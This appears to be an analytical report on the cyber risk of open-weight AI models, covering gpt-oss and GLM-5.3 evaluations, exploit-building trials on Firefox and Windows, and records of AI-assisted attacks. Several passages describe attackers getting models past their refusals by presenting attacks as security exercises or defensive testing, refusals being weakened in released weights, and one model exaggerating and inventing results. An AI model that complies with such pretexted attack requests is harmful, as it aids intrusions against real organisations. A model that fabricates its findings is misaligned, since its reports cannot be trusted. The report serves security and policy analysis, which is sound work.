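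For biology, Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three existing open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain these models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do. They made no such comparison in the cyber tests, so their view that the release added little cyber risk rests mainly on gpt-oss's low absolute ability.

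In the 2025 version, the researchers wrote that their results had contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and concluded that the net new harm from the release "is limited".

That judgement was reasonable for August 2025, but the scores are now out of date. Within a year, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 in CAISI's cyber tests (2026), and Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step range once. OpenAI's and AISI's ranges are different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but in August 2025 no model could finish even an easy range.

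### What the argument assumes

The value of a worst-case test depends on its assumptions about the adversary. OpenAI assumed an adversary with a good deal of money but without the means to build a comparable model. METR points out that OpenAI didn't ask it to consider actors with more resources. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the result, giving everyone else a better starting point. The start-up need not intend any harm, and an attacker who downloads the new version doesn't need a large training budget.

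GLM-5.3 shows how much a well-equipped company can improve a model with further training. It has the same base model as GLM-5.2, but Z.ai measured an increase from 24.4% to 54.4% in about two months on ExploitBench, the test of building exploits for Chrome's V8. Anyone making a worst-case estimate for GLM-5.2 in June would have had to anticipate that increase. Z.ai trained on far more than a few hundred challenges. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company needed more practice environments than its developers could build, and had AI agents build them.

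OpenAI could answer that Z.ai isn't the adversary it had in mind, and that a company able to do such training can make its own model without gpt-oss. That is a good reply about the risk from Z.ai itself. It works less well for an organisation that has money and computing power but no base model of comparable quality, because published weights supply one.

The GLM-5.3 result is also a reason to doubt that small gains in one experiment show a fixed ceiling. Wallace and colleagues traced most of gpt-oss's failures to general weaknesses in how it worked through long tasks. Z.ai trained its model on long software engineering tasks, and its hacking ability improved too. Z.ai says the ability emerged from this broader training, according to the business news site KrASIA, but Axios reports that the company also trained the model on security tasks. On either account, a model can become much better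 at attacks through training that has mostly ordinary uses, and a test that adds training only on security challenges could miss this.

Scoring below the best closed model is not enough to make a release safe. GLM-5.3 scored well below the leading closed models on ExploitBench, and Z.ai still thought it risky enough to delay. If a model only had to be no better than the closed frontier, each stronger closed model would let developers publish more capable weights. OpenAI avoided this problem by adding that o3, its comparison model, was itself below High, so its argument depends mostly on that judgement.

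Outsiders can't check how OpenAI decides whether to class a model as High. When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic decision. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI says that METR and two other outside reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers considered most urgent.

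Better harnesses and training methods can also make a worst-case estimate out of date after release. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their harnesses were simple and that earlier work had got better results by splitting a task among several agents. OpenAI declined an outside recommendation to apply a stronger harness to all the tests because it expected little further gain, although its model card describes the scores as likely lower bounds. Japan's institute later changed three settings and saw GLM-5.3's score rise nearly fourteenfold. That result is a reason to take seriously the possibility of larger gains from a better harness, although the changes corrected a faulty set-up rather than improving a good one.

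For gpt-oss, errors of this kind probably did little damage. An attacker in late 2026 has better open-weight models to start from, and so has less reason to spend a large sum improving gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's estimate had to hold only until stronger weights became public. This gives little reassurance about releases in general, because it depends on somebody else publishing a more capable model. Wallace and colleagues warned that developers should also look at absolute risk, because otherwise a series of small advances could take open-weight models to High without any single release adding much risk. They also thought that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

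### Z.ai's delayed release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for about two weeks to do further safety evaluation and strengthen safeguards. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the delay to cyber capability that "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up training, and also reports the company's own scores.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
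|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: finding known flaws | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: building exploits | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved, 2-hour budget | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym: tasks solved, 6-hour budget | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models at finding flaws but was clearly behind at exploiting them. Even with the longer time budget, it solved 15% of ExploitGym's 869 tasks. Z.ai adjusted the budgets for how fast each model produces text, so they don't measure actual hours elapsed. The article *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company Noze, adds that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3 and two other Chinese models as models it tested itself on ExploitGym, so comparisons along the two ExploitGym rows are less reliable. Independent testers later got broadly similar ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.3.

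All these scores are for the model as Z.ai trained it. The card reports no attempt to find out how dangerous others could make it, which was the purpose of OpenAI's study. Z.ai may have tested this privately, but nobody outside the company can use unpublished results to judge the release.

During the delay, customers could use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own services, where the company could block requests. It reserved the most sensitive security functions for selected partners and verified users. Z.ai invited organisations working in AI, cybersecurity, research and technology to apply to its *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*. It also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws at their maintainers' request.

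The weights appeared on 25 August, according to Noze. Z.ai announced them on the evening of 28 August, according to a report on the Chinese site IT之家, *GLM-5.3*. They have their own licence, which repeats the MIT licence almost word for word and lets anyone run, alter, share and sell the model. The one added condition is that a company whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any twelve months must pass a security review before selling access to the model as a service. Z.ai decides the scope of the review.

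The condition does almost nothing to stop attackers, who don't run cloud businesses of that size and wouldn't ask permission anyway. It applies to the largest hosting companies, which are probably the best able to monitor their customers, and a review might lead some of them to add safeguards. Smaller hosts and people who use their own hardware don't need a review.

### What two weeks can change

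OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most capable security models and have set no date for ending that requirement. Z.ai's restrictions lasted two weeks. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open-weight models with cyber skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Brockman was criticising a competitor, but the objection doesn't depend on that, because a temporary restriction helps only if it produces something that lasts after the weights are released.

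Stronger refusals don't last once a model's weights are published. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers could weaken the released model's refusals while it still performed most of its normal tasks. Any work Z.ai did on refusals during the two weeks still protects people who use its hosted service, but it doesn't limit an attacker who has the weights. Z.ai had also reserved some abilities for vetted partners, but the published weights contain those abilities.

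If a partner uses the model to find a flaw in other people's software, and the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix, the flaw stays fixed after the weights are published. Z.ai announced that its models and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. But MyBigPlunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of them, about 2%, were public at the time. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the projects. Maintainers may have quietly fixed some of those, but two weeks is very little time to deal with that many.

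Even a finished fix takes time to reach users. Anthropic notes that a large share of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are public but that only some device owners have patched. A short delay before release could make this worse for a while, because attackers would receive a capable model before users had installed the fixes that maintainers had hurried out. A delay long enough for users to install the fixes would avoid the problem, but that could take months.

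Z.ai's delay also didn't hold back attackers who could make do with a smaller model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, written while the main model's weights were still unavailable, reports that the company had already released those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. According to Kumari, Anthropic later used Flash to build an exploit from two known flaws for about $20.

A delay can also give a developer time to learn something that persuades it to cancel the release. Cancelling would have been Z.ai's most effective safeguard, but it was possible only before the weights were released. The company made cancelling harder by naming an approximate release date in advance. Two weeks was also a short time for outsiders to examine the model. CAISI had taken 22 days from the release of GLM-5.2 to complete its assessment, and it published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three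 weeks after the weights were released.

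## Trials on real software

Once GLM-5.3's weights were public, anyone could try the model on programs that people use. In September and October 2026, Anthropic and the research group Epoch AI published trials on browsers, drivers and device software. In June, Anthropic had run a larger study of how well its own closed models could turn published fixes for Firefox and Windows into exploits.

A real program is harder to attack in some ways than a constructed test. An attack may not be possible at all, any flaw is surrounded by a lot of sound code, and other protections may stop an attack that gets past the first. If the flaw is new, the model can't have memorised the answer, which removes a doubt that Irregular raised about GLM-5.3's scores on planted flaws.

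Trials of this kind are also slow and expensive, and they need people who can tell a working exploit from a convincing failure, so they tend to be rare. Researchers who find a new flaw normally report it, and once the maintainers have fixed it, nobody can repeat the trial on the current version. One success shows that a result is possible, but not how often it would happen. Failures are even harder to interpret, because the program may be sound, the model may be too weak, or the researchers may have given it poor instructions.

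### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic combined standard tests with sessions in which researchers directed the model at real software, all in isolated environments. Kumari reports that on ExploitBench, the test built from 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%) and Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7%). If the two models were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time, and more often if attempts on the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together. The result therefore gives no real reason to rank one model above the other.

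Anthropic also has an internal test in which success means taking full control of what a program executes. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, and Tom's Hardware reports 6% for Mythos Preview, a difference of two tasks. GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash all scored zero, which is more informative than the two-task difference. A model with a true success rate of 4% would fail all 100 tasks only about 2% of the time (0.96^100 ≈ 0.017). But a model with a true rate of 1% would fail them all more than a third of the time, so the four models that scored zero may have had a little of the same ability.

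GLM-5.3 achieved more in sessions with researchers. In one, it worked on a browser for about a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws in the part that runs web pages' code and combined them into an exploit that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Anthropic's researchers also found exploitable flaws in wireless drivers, graphics drivers and software for devices exposed to a network. They reported the browser flaws to the browser's maintainer and were still reviewing the others when Anthropic published the study.

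In another trial, a researcher gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, including a recently disclosed one in Chrome, and the model combined the flaws into a working exploit. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of the researcher's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

The $20.40 covers the model's work in the attempt that Anthropic described, but not the researcher's pay or any failed attempts. It is also the price of a hosted service, and Tom's Hardware doubts that an ordinary criminal could afford to run the full-size GLM-5.3 privately. The site estimates that generating 100 million tokens on eight rented accelerators would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422, assuming the machines produce a single stream of text at 100 tokens per second. That estimate is reasonable for one private attack, but it overstates the cost per attack of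 running many, because operators normally run many streams at once on the same hardware, which lowers the cost of each considerably.

How long a person paid attention is a weak measure of how much they contributed. The people in these sessions were security researchers, who knew which software was worth examining and what a promising result looked like. Someone without that background might spend 20 minutes and get nothing.

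Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its customers can switch to cheaper open-weight models. Tom's Hardware notes that the company was considering a stock market listing and calling for more regulation of AI, though it describes a commercial motive as speculation. A company with these interests might exaggerate how dangerous a rival's model is. Anthropic also chose to compare GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which dates from April, although it had stronger models by August. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% in Z.ai's results and Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek. GLM-5.3 had therefore roughly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits for V8, but not with Anthropic's stronger models.

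CAISI, which sells no models, estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the American frontier, which fits the interval between Mythos Preview in April and GLM-5.3 in August. The model also failed often in CAISI's tests. TecnoAndroid's *GLM 5.3 sfida Claude Mythos negli exploit secondo Anthropic* gives scores of 40.4% on SEC-Bench Pro, one of CAISI's four tests, but only 9.4% on ExploitGym and 7.7% on OSS-Fuzz. When Japan's institute ran the same 41 V8 tasks with working settings, GLM-5.3 reached the top grade in eight, or 20%, which is not far from Anthropic's 12% given how few tasks there are.

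None of these benchmark results confirms the new browser flaws or the $20 exploit, for which the evidence is Anthropic's own account. The best outside support for the browser session came a month later, when Epoch AI researchers got a similar result using a different method.

### How fast a fix becomes an exploit

Skilled people used to need weeks to work out a flaw from its published fix. @IT's *MythosがN-day攻撃までの時間を大幅短縮 わずか1時間でエクスプロイト生成* (2026) notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft published the fix. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

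Anthropic's June study measured how much its models had shortened that work. It used 18 security fixes that Mozilla released in February and March 2026 for SpiderMonkey, the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code. The researchers gave each model the public code changes and copies of SpiderMonkey from before and after each fix, but not Mozilla's private bug reports. The model first had to produce a proof of concept that triggered the flaw, then build an exploit that retrieved a secret SpiderMonkey should have protected. An exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the repaired one, which ruled out successes unrelated to the fix.

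Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 flaws, 13 of them within 40 minutes. It then built eight working exploits in about twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits*. The first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming public, 18 days before Mozilla released the version of Firefox that included the fix. An attacker that fast would have had more than two weeks before any user could have installed it.

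Firefox should have been one of the harder cases for an attacker, because it updates itself and Mozilla had recently moved from monthly to weekly minor releases. Windows was harder in a different way, because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. The researchers therefore gave the models the compiled programs, a machine-made reconstruction of the source, and Microsoft's public notices about 21 flaws in the core of the system. A full exploit of one of these flaws had to give a restricted user account complete control of the machine.

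| Model | Firefox: flaws triggered (of 18) | Firefox: working exploits | Windows: flaws triggered (of 21) | Windows: full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | 1 | 13 | 0 |

The models differed much more in building exploits than in triggering flaws. Opus 4.8 triggered most of the flaws that Mythos Preview did, but it built a quarter as many Firefox exploits and none for Windows.

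Unlike most trials on real software, this one included repeated runs. The Decoder reports that the researchers gave the models 50 attempts at each of 18 Firefox flaws, and that Mythos Preview triggered seven of them every time. Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 were that consistent on only one flaw each. Fifty successes in 50 attempts make it very likely that the true success rate is above 94%. An attacker needs only one success, but a researcher comparing two models needs consistent results, because with a single run each, luck could easily change the result on most of these flaws.

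The eight Windows exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each. According to @IT, Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview still triggered 13 of those 14 and gained full control through one. Anthropic points out that such ratings assume a human attacker. Companies use the ratings to decide which fixes to install first, so some may now install them in the wrong order. Even companies that use Microsoft's automatic update service need about seven days to get a fix to 90% of their machines.

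According to Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* (2026), the researchers concluded that one person could now turn a month's worth of fixes into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". The measurements support the cost and speed fairly closely, although the measured time was twelve hours, which is longer than an afternoon. They don't establish the claim about expertise, because specialists chose the fixes, prepared the materials and set up the tests. All six models were Anthropic's own, and the strongest was available only to selected organisations, so the study left open whether someone with only downloaded weights could do the same.

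### Open weights in the patch gap

Epoch AI tested that in October with GLM-5.3. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to resemble an unsophisticated attacker with limited money. The target was all of Firefox, with its usual protections in place, whereas Anthropic's June study had covered only SpiderMonkey. To succeed, the model had to produce a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker without the visitor clicking on anything.

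GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, some simple tools and whatever information was public on the day Mozilla released that version. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that after one instruction it worked without further help, identifying which of Mozilla's code changes were security fixes and choosing which flaws to use. It successfully attacked all six versions that were current between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. The fixes appeared after Z.ai had published the model's weights, so GLM-5.3 could not have learned them in training.

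All six trials succeeded, but they were not independent, because three of the versions were minor updates to the other three. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October, and they expect the fix to make similar attacks harder in future. A trial on Firefox 159 would therefore be better evidence of how durable the ability is than a seventh success on an older version.

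The same approach failed on Chrome, even though Epoch spent around $100,000 on the attempt, about as much as on all its Firefox work. Ament and colleagues don't regard this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. That is a reasonable warning about the future, but Chrome is the more widely used browser, and at present an attacker with GLM-5.3 and a similar budget could not be sure of getting anything for the money.

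Epoch used GLM-5.3 through commercial providers, including Z.ai, and presented the work as a security exercise. None of the providers refused or blocked it. Anthropic had found that a similar pretext worked in 64% of its tests of the released model. An attacker therefore may not need to own expensive hardware or alter the weights, at least while hosting companies monitor their customers so little.

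Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and to shorten the time between publishing a fix and releasing the update that contains it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates weekly. If a maker publishes a fix seven days before the update and an attacker needs two days to build an exploit, users are exposed for five days, plus the time they take to install the update. Shortening the seven days to three would cut the five days to one. A faster attacker would undo part of that gain, so keeping the fix private until release is the more dependable measure, but it is harder for open-source projects, whose developers work in public.

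### Recognising a flaw and finding one

These studies gave the models very different amounts of help in knowing where to look.

| Trial | What the researchers supplied | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | A flawed program and its fix | Built exploits for known flaws |
| Anthropic's June study | One fix at a time, with the versions before and after | Triggered the flaws and built exploits |
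| Anthropic's trial of GLM-5.3-Flash | Public information on two known flaws | Combined the two |
| Epoch's Firefox trials | The browser and everything public on release day | Chose the flaws and combined them |
| Anthropic's browser session | The browser | Found new flaws and combined them |

Explaining a flaw in code is much easier when somebody has already picked out the passage that contains it. A large program may contain thousands of passages that look slightly suspicious, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose a model examines 10,000 passages, ten of which contain a real flaw, and is right 95% of the time on flawed and harmless passages alike. It will flag nine or ten of the real flaws and about 500 harmless passages, so roughly 98% of its reports will be false alarms. The same model would look almost perfect if it were tested on only the ten flawed passages, because there would be no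 harmless ones to flag.

Models do much worse in published tests where they search code without such help. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested models on finding a common type of flaw that lets one user open another user's records. It used the F1 score, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost* reports an F1 score of 23.8% for GLM-5.3 and 23.6% for Claude Opus 4.8. A model that found half of the flaws would get about that score if five in six of its reports were wrong. GLM-5.3 cost 15 cents for each real flaw it found, compared with $1.04 for Opus 4.8, but someone still has to sort the real flaws from the false alarms.

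GLM-5.2 scored 26.8% on the same test, higher than its successor, GLM-5.3. Semgrep warns that scores for this type of flaw vary from run to run, so GLM-5.3 may not be any worse. But there was no gain comparable to the one on ExploitBench, where Z.ai's further training more than doubled the model's score. The training seems to have improved the model's ability to build exploits more than its ability to find flaws, at least flaws of this type.

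Closed models have searched whole programs successfully. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that work with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive flaws in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos Preview then identified 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla's engineers know the program better than any attacker, and they could check the reports against their own tests. The figures also don't isolate the effect of changing the model, because Mozilla doesn't say the two searches took equal effort. Even so, such a large increase makes it hard to argue that these models only recognise flaws that people have already found.

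The evidence for open-weight models is thinner. It consists mainly of Anthropic's browser session, the flaws its researchers found in drivers and device software, and Z.ai's list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. Chinese security teams helped compile that list, so it is weak evidence of what the model could do alone. Anthropic's session showed that GLM-5.3 can find new flaws in real programs, but nobody has publicly measured how often it does so or how many false reports it produces.

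Two trials on Chrome suggest that it helps a model to be told where to look. After a researcher picked out two known flaws, GLM-5.3-Flash combined them into an exploit for about $20. The larger GLM-5.3 had to choose among public fixes itself and made no progress with $100,000. The trials had different goals and targets, so the ratio of their costs is a poor measure of how much the researcher's choice helped.

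### Weights, harness and expert

The clearest evidence about the weights comes from trials that gave different models the same tasks. In Anthropic's June study, Mythos Preview built eight Firefox exploits, while Opus 4.8 built only two from the same fixes. On Anthropic's internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control in four tasks, while GLM-5.2, which has the same base model, did so in none. In these trials, the weights seem to account for most of the difference between success and failure at turning a known flaw into a working exploit.

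A faulty harness can make a model look less capable than it is, as happened in the Japanese institute's first run of GLM-5.3. But correcting the settings barely helped GLM-5.2, so a good harness apparently couldn't make up for skill that the weights lacked. Epoch's tools were also simple, which suggests that GLM-5.3 doesn't need an elaborate harness to attack Firefox.

However, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the security company AISLE claimed its system of AI agents was already outperforming Mythos in several tests. If that is right, a well-designed harness can make up for a weaker model in some kinds of work. But AISLE sells the system and could have chosen tests that favor it. Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the same flaws as Mythos without using such models.

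Anthropic's researchers accept part of this argument. According to Help Net Security, they thought that models had probably been able to build exploits from published fixes for some time, given a good enough harness and enough patience, and that Mythos Preview had mainly changed the speed and volume. That would be throughput uplift more than capability uplift. GLM-5.3 may also add less risk if a patient attacker with an older open-weight model could already do some of what Epoch demonstrated, although GLM-5.2's score of zero on Anthropic's internal test suggests that this attacker would often have failed.

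The expert's contribution is the hardest to measure because most of it comes before the model starts work. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 no help after the opening instruction, but they had spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox project as a whole. Six attacks at $1,000 each account for about 6% of that. Some of the rest paid for an offline environment that reproduced what was public on each release date, which an attacker working in the present wouldn't need. The money also covered preliminary tests, and a newcomer would have to pay for some equivalent. But most of that cost arises only once. Anyone with a working set-up can reuse it on the next release for about another $1,000, and can share it as easily as a file of weights.

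An expert using GLM-5.3 therefore still chooses the target, prepares the set-up and checks the results, but can leave much of the slow work in between to the model. That should let one skilled attacker pursue many more targets. It is less certain whether an unskilled person could use the model to attack a browser, because Anthropic and Epoch both had researchers, not novices, run their trials.

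## Records of real attacks

In Anthropic's and Epoch's trials, skilled researchers worked on targets they had chosen for study. Records of real attacks cover what criminals and spies do with models, and whom they harm. But investigators can detect some kinds of model use much more easily than others, and the hardest to detect is the use of an open-weight model on an attacker's own machine.

### What investigators can see

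When an attacker uses a closed model, the developer has a log of the requests. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe writes that an attacker could open false accounts and talk the model into helping, but a later investigation could still expose the attacker's techniques, goals and targets. Saxe believes this risk held attackers back from using AI agents until GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model they could run privately.

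When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, the developer has no log of its use, so investigators rely on other traces. A victim's computers may record the commands they receive, but usually not which model wrote them. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm that follows Chinese hacking groups, couldn't always identify the model a group had used, according to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. Much of the best evidence comes from attackers' mistakes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, read one attacker's files and chat logs because the attacker's AI agent had accidentally exposed them to the internet.

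This skews any count of attacks by type of model. Suppose that 1,000 attackers use closed services and another 1,000 run open-weight models privately. If developers catch and report 20% of the first group, and investigators discover 2% of the second, the public record will contain 200 cases with closed models and 20 with open ones. Closed models would appear ten times as popular with attackers, even though equal numbers used each type.

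Counts based on attackers' exposed servers avoid part of this problem, since an investigator can find such a server whichever model the attacker used. But they overrepresent careless attackers, and someone who takes the trouble to run a model privately is probably more careful than most.

The phrase "used an open-weight model" is also ambiguous. An attacker may run the weights on private hardware, or may pay a company, often the model's developer, to run them. A company that runs the model can log and block requests. If it doesn't, the attack is evidence of weak safeguards at that company, and it might have gone the same way if the developer had never published the weights.

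### What closed services have recorded

The largest published set of cases comes from a closed service. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more accounts than these, but chose the cases for which it had enough detail.

Of the 832 users, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to prepare for attacks, such as by writing malicious software, while 54 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. During the year, use shifted towards work inside compromised networks. Anthropic scored 33% of the users as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Since Anthropic designed the score and selected the cases, some of that rise may come from changes in what it detected. The analysis also found that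 the number of techniques a user employs is now a poor measure of skill. The least skilled users employed about 16 on average and the most skilled about 20, because the model could supply what a novice lacked.

Closed access doesn't prevent all misuse, since the holders of all these accounts had used Claude for malicious work before Anthropic banned them. The company running a closed service can still interrupt misuse and learn from it. The analysis doesn't include how many attackers Anthropic missed, or how many of those it banned opened new accounts or switched to another model, so it can't establish how much the interruptions helped. A ban also doesn't remove malicious software that the user has already saved.

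The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. The company attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group that had deceived Claude Code into treating the attacks as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the model carried out an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work against roughly thirty organisations, people stepped in at a few decision points, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model also exaggerated its findings and invented some results, so the operators had to check its work.

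Closed access again failed to prevent the attack, but The Information reports that Anthropic banned the accounts and alerted the targets. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, no developer could have done either, and the public might never have learned that a model was involved. The group may have accepted the risk of detection because the most capable agents were available only on other people's servers. AISI put open-weight models 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at cyber tasks for most of 2025.

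Less capable attackers have used closed models too. OODA Loop's *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* describes one such case from 2026. The baseline for measuring the added risk from open weights should include what such attackers can do with closed models before someone stops them.

### Malicious programs that call a model

In July 2025, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported a malicious program called LameHug, which attackers had sent from a compromised email account. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE* (2025) attributes it to APT28, a group that Western governments link to Russian military intelligence. LameHug contained descriptions of its tasks in ordinary language. While running, it sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and executed the commands the model returned. Gianpaolo Russo, an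 engineer at the American research organisation MITRE, called the operation "fairly primitive" and saw it as a trial run. The attackers had scripted all the decisions and left the model only low-level work.

LameHug was a real attack, but PromptLock, which became public a month later, was a research prototype. The security company ESET found it on a site where people submit suspicious files for analysis, and at first it looked like the work of criminals. A headline in ITPro's *A notorious hacker group is ramping up cloud-based ransomware attacks* described it as possibly the first "AI-powered" ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had written it for an academic study and uploaded it themselves during testing. PromptLock used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

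Both programs depended on a model's weights to generate commands that a programmer would normally have written into the code in advance. This is the most literal sense in which weights can be part of malicious software, but it is a narrow one. Neither set of weights had been built for crime, and the malicious part was the text that the programs sent to the model. Much conventional malware similarly relies on the command tools built into Windows, which nobody classes as malware.

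LameHug reached its model through Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face could have disabled every copy at once by blocking the requests. PromptLock was designed to use a model running under the operator's control, so no outside company could have cut it off. Published weights therefore let an attacker avoid relying on a company that could disable the program. However, a model file of nearly 13 gibibytes is hard to put on a victim's computer unnoticed, and if the attacker keeps it on a separate server, investigators can find that server. Researchers have since built a self-replicating program that runs entirely on local open-weight models, according to a June 2026 headline listed by Mondaq, but it was also an experiment.

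### Open-weight models in the attacks of 2026

In 2026 attackers began to let models run longer parts of an intrusion. They usually did this with a free harness written for penetration testing, in which security staff make authorised attempts to break into their own or a client's systems.

The early results were poor. The attacker whose files Unit 42 could read had connected DeepSeek to a harness called Hermes Agent. In a May 2026 session, the agent picked its own targets and moved to another kind of software when its attack on the first failed, but it never broke in. The same person, working by hand, took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems.

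That case also gives some evidence on whether safeguards on closed models push attackers towards open ones. The attacker had set up access to Claude Code and to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it linked to the campaign before hearing from Unit 42. The researchers think the closed providers' controls probably led the attacker to choose DeepSeek. But the attacker used DeepSeek through the company's own service, so DeepSeek could have refused the requests too.

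By late summer, agents running on open-weight models were breaking into organisations' systems. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes a second Unit 42 investigation, which covered 25 operations that Chinese-speaking attackers ran in August and September with a harness called Cairn. GLM-5.2 powered 13 of the operations, DeepSeek V4 Flash eight and DeepSeek V4 Pro four, and none of the models refused. The attackers obtained access or data at 10 of at least 19 target organisations, which included chip companies, defence bodies and human rights groups. At an American teachers' union, they gained access to more than a million member records.

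Unit 42 believes one person or a small team ran all of this, with attempts against 19 organisations within two weeks. They used familiar weaknesses, and Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume of exploitation but not its sophistication. Rodriguez and colleagues would call that throughput uplift. The attackers also did some of the groundwork themselves. One task started with information about the target's remote access system that somebody must have gathered beforehand.

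Other attackers combined open and closed models. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites from 25 September and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker paid about $5,000 to use DeepSeek and Claude Code, or about $50 per breach. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026) reports similar figures from the security company NorForge, which found a group with more than 1,100 attack projects, about one in ten of which reached its goal. These appear to be the same campaign, so adding the two reports together would probably count it twice. The hacker also split the work between two models, so the 100 breaches cannot be assigned to either one. Deepwatch describes the same division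 of labour in a suspected Chinese state campaign, with DeepSeek V4 Pro doing the reasoning and Claude Code carrying out the commands.

The most widely used harness was ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer released in July 2026. CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that a Chinese espionage group it calls Vapor Panda had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. The group ran it mainly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) counts about 140 victims, including intrusions that CrowdStrike inferred with moderate confidence.

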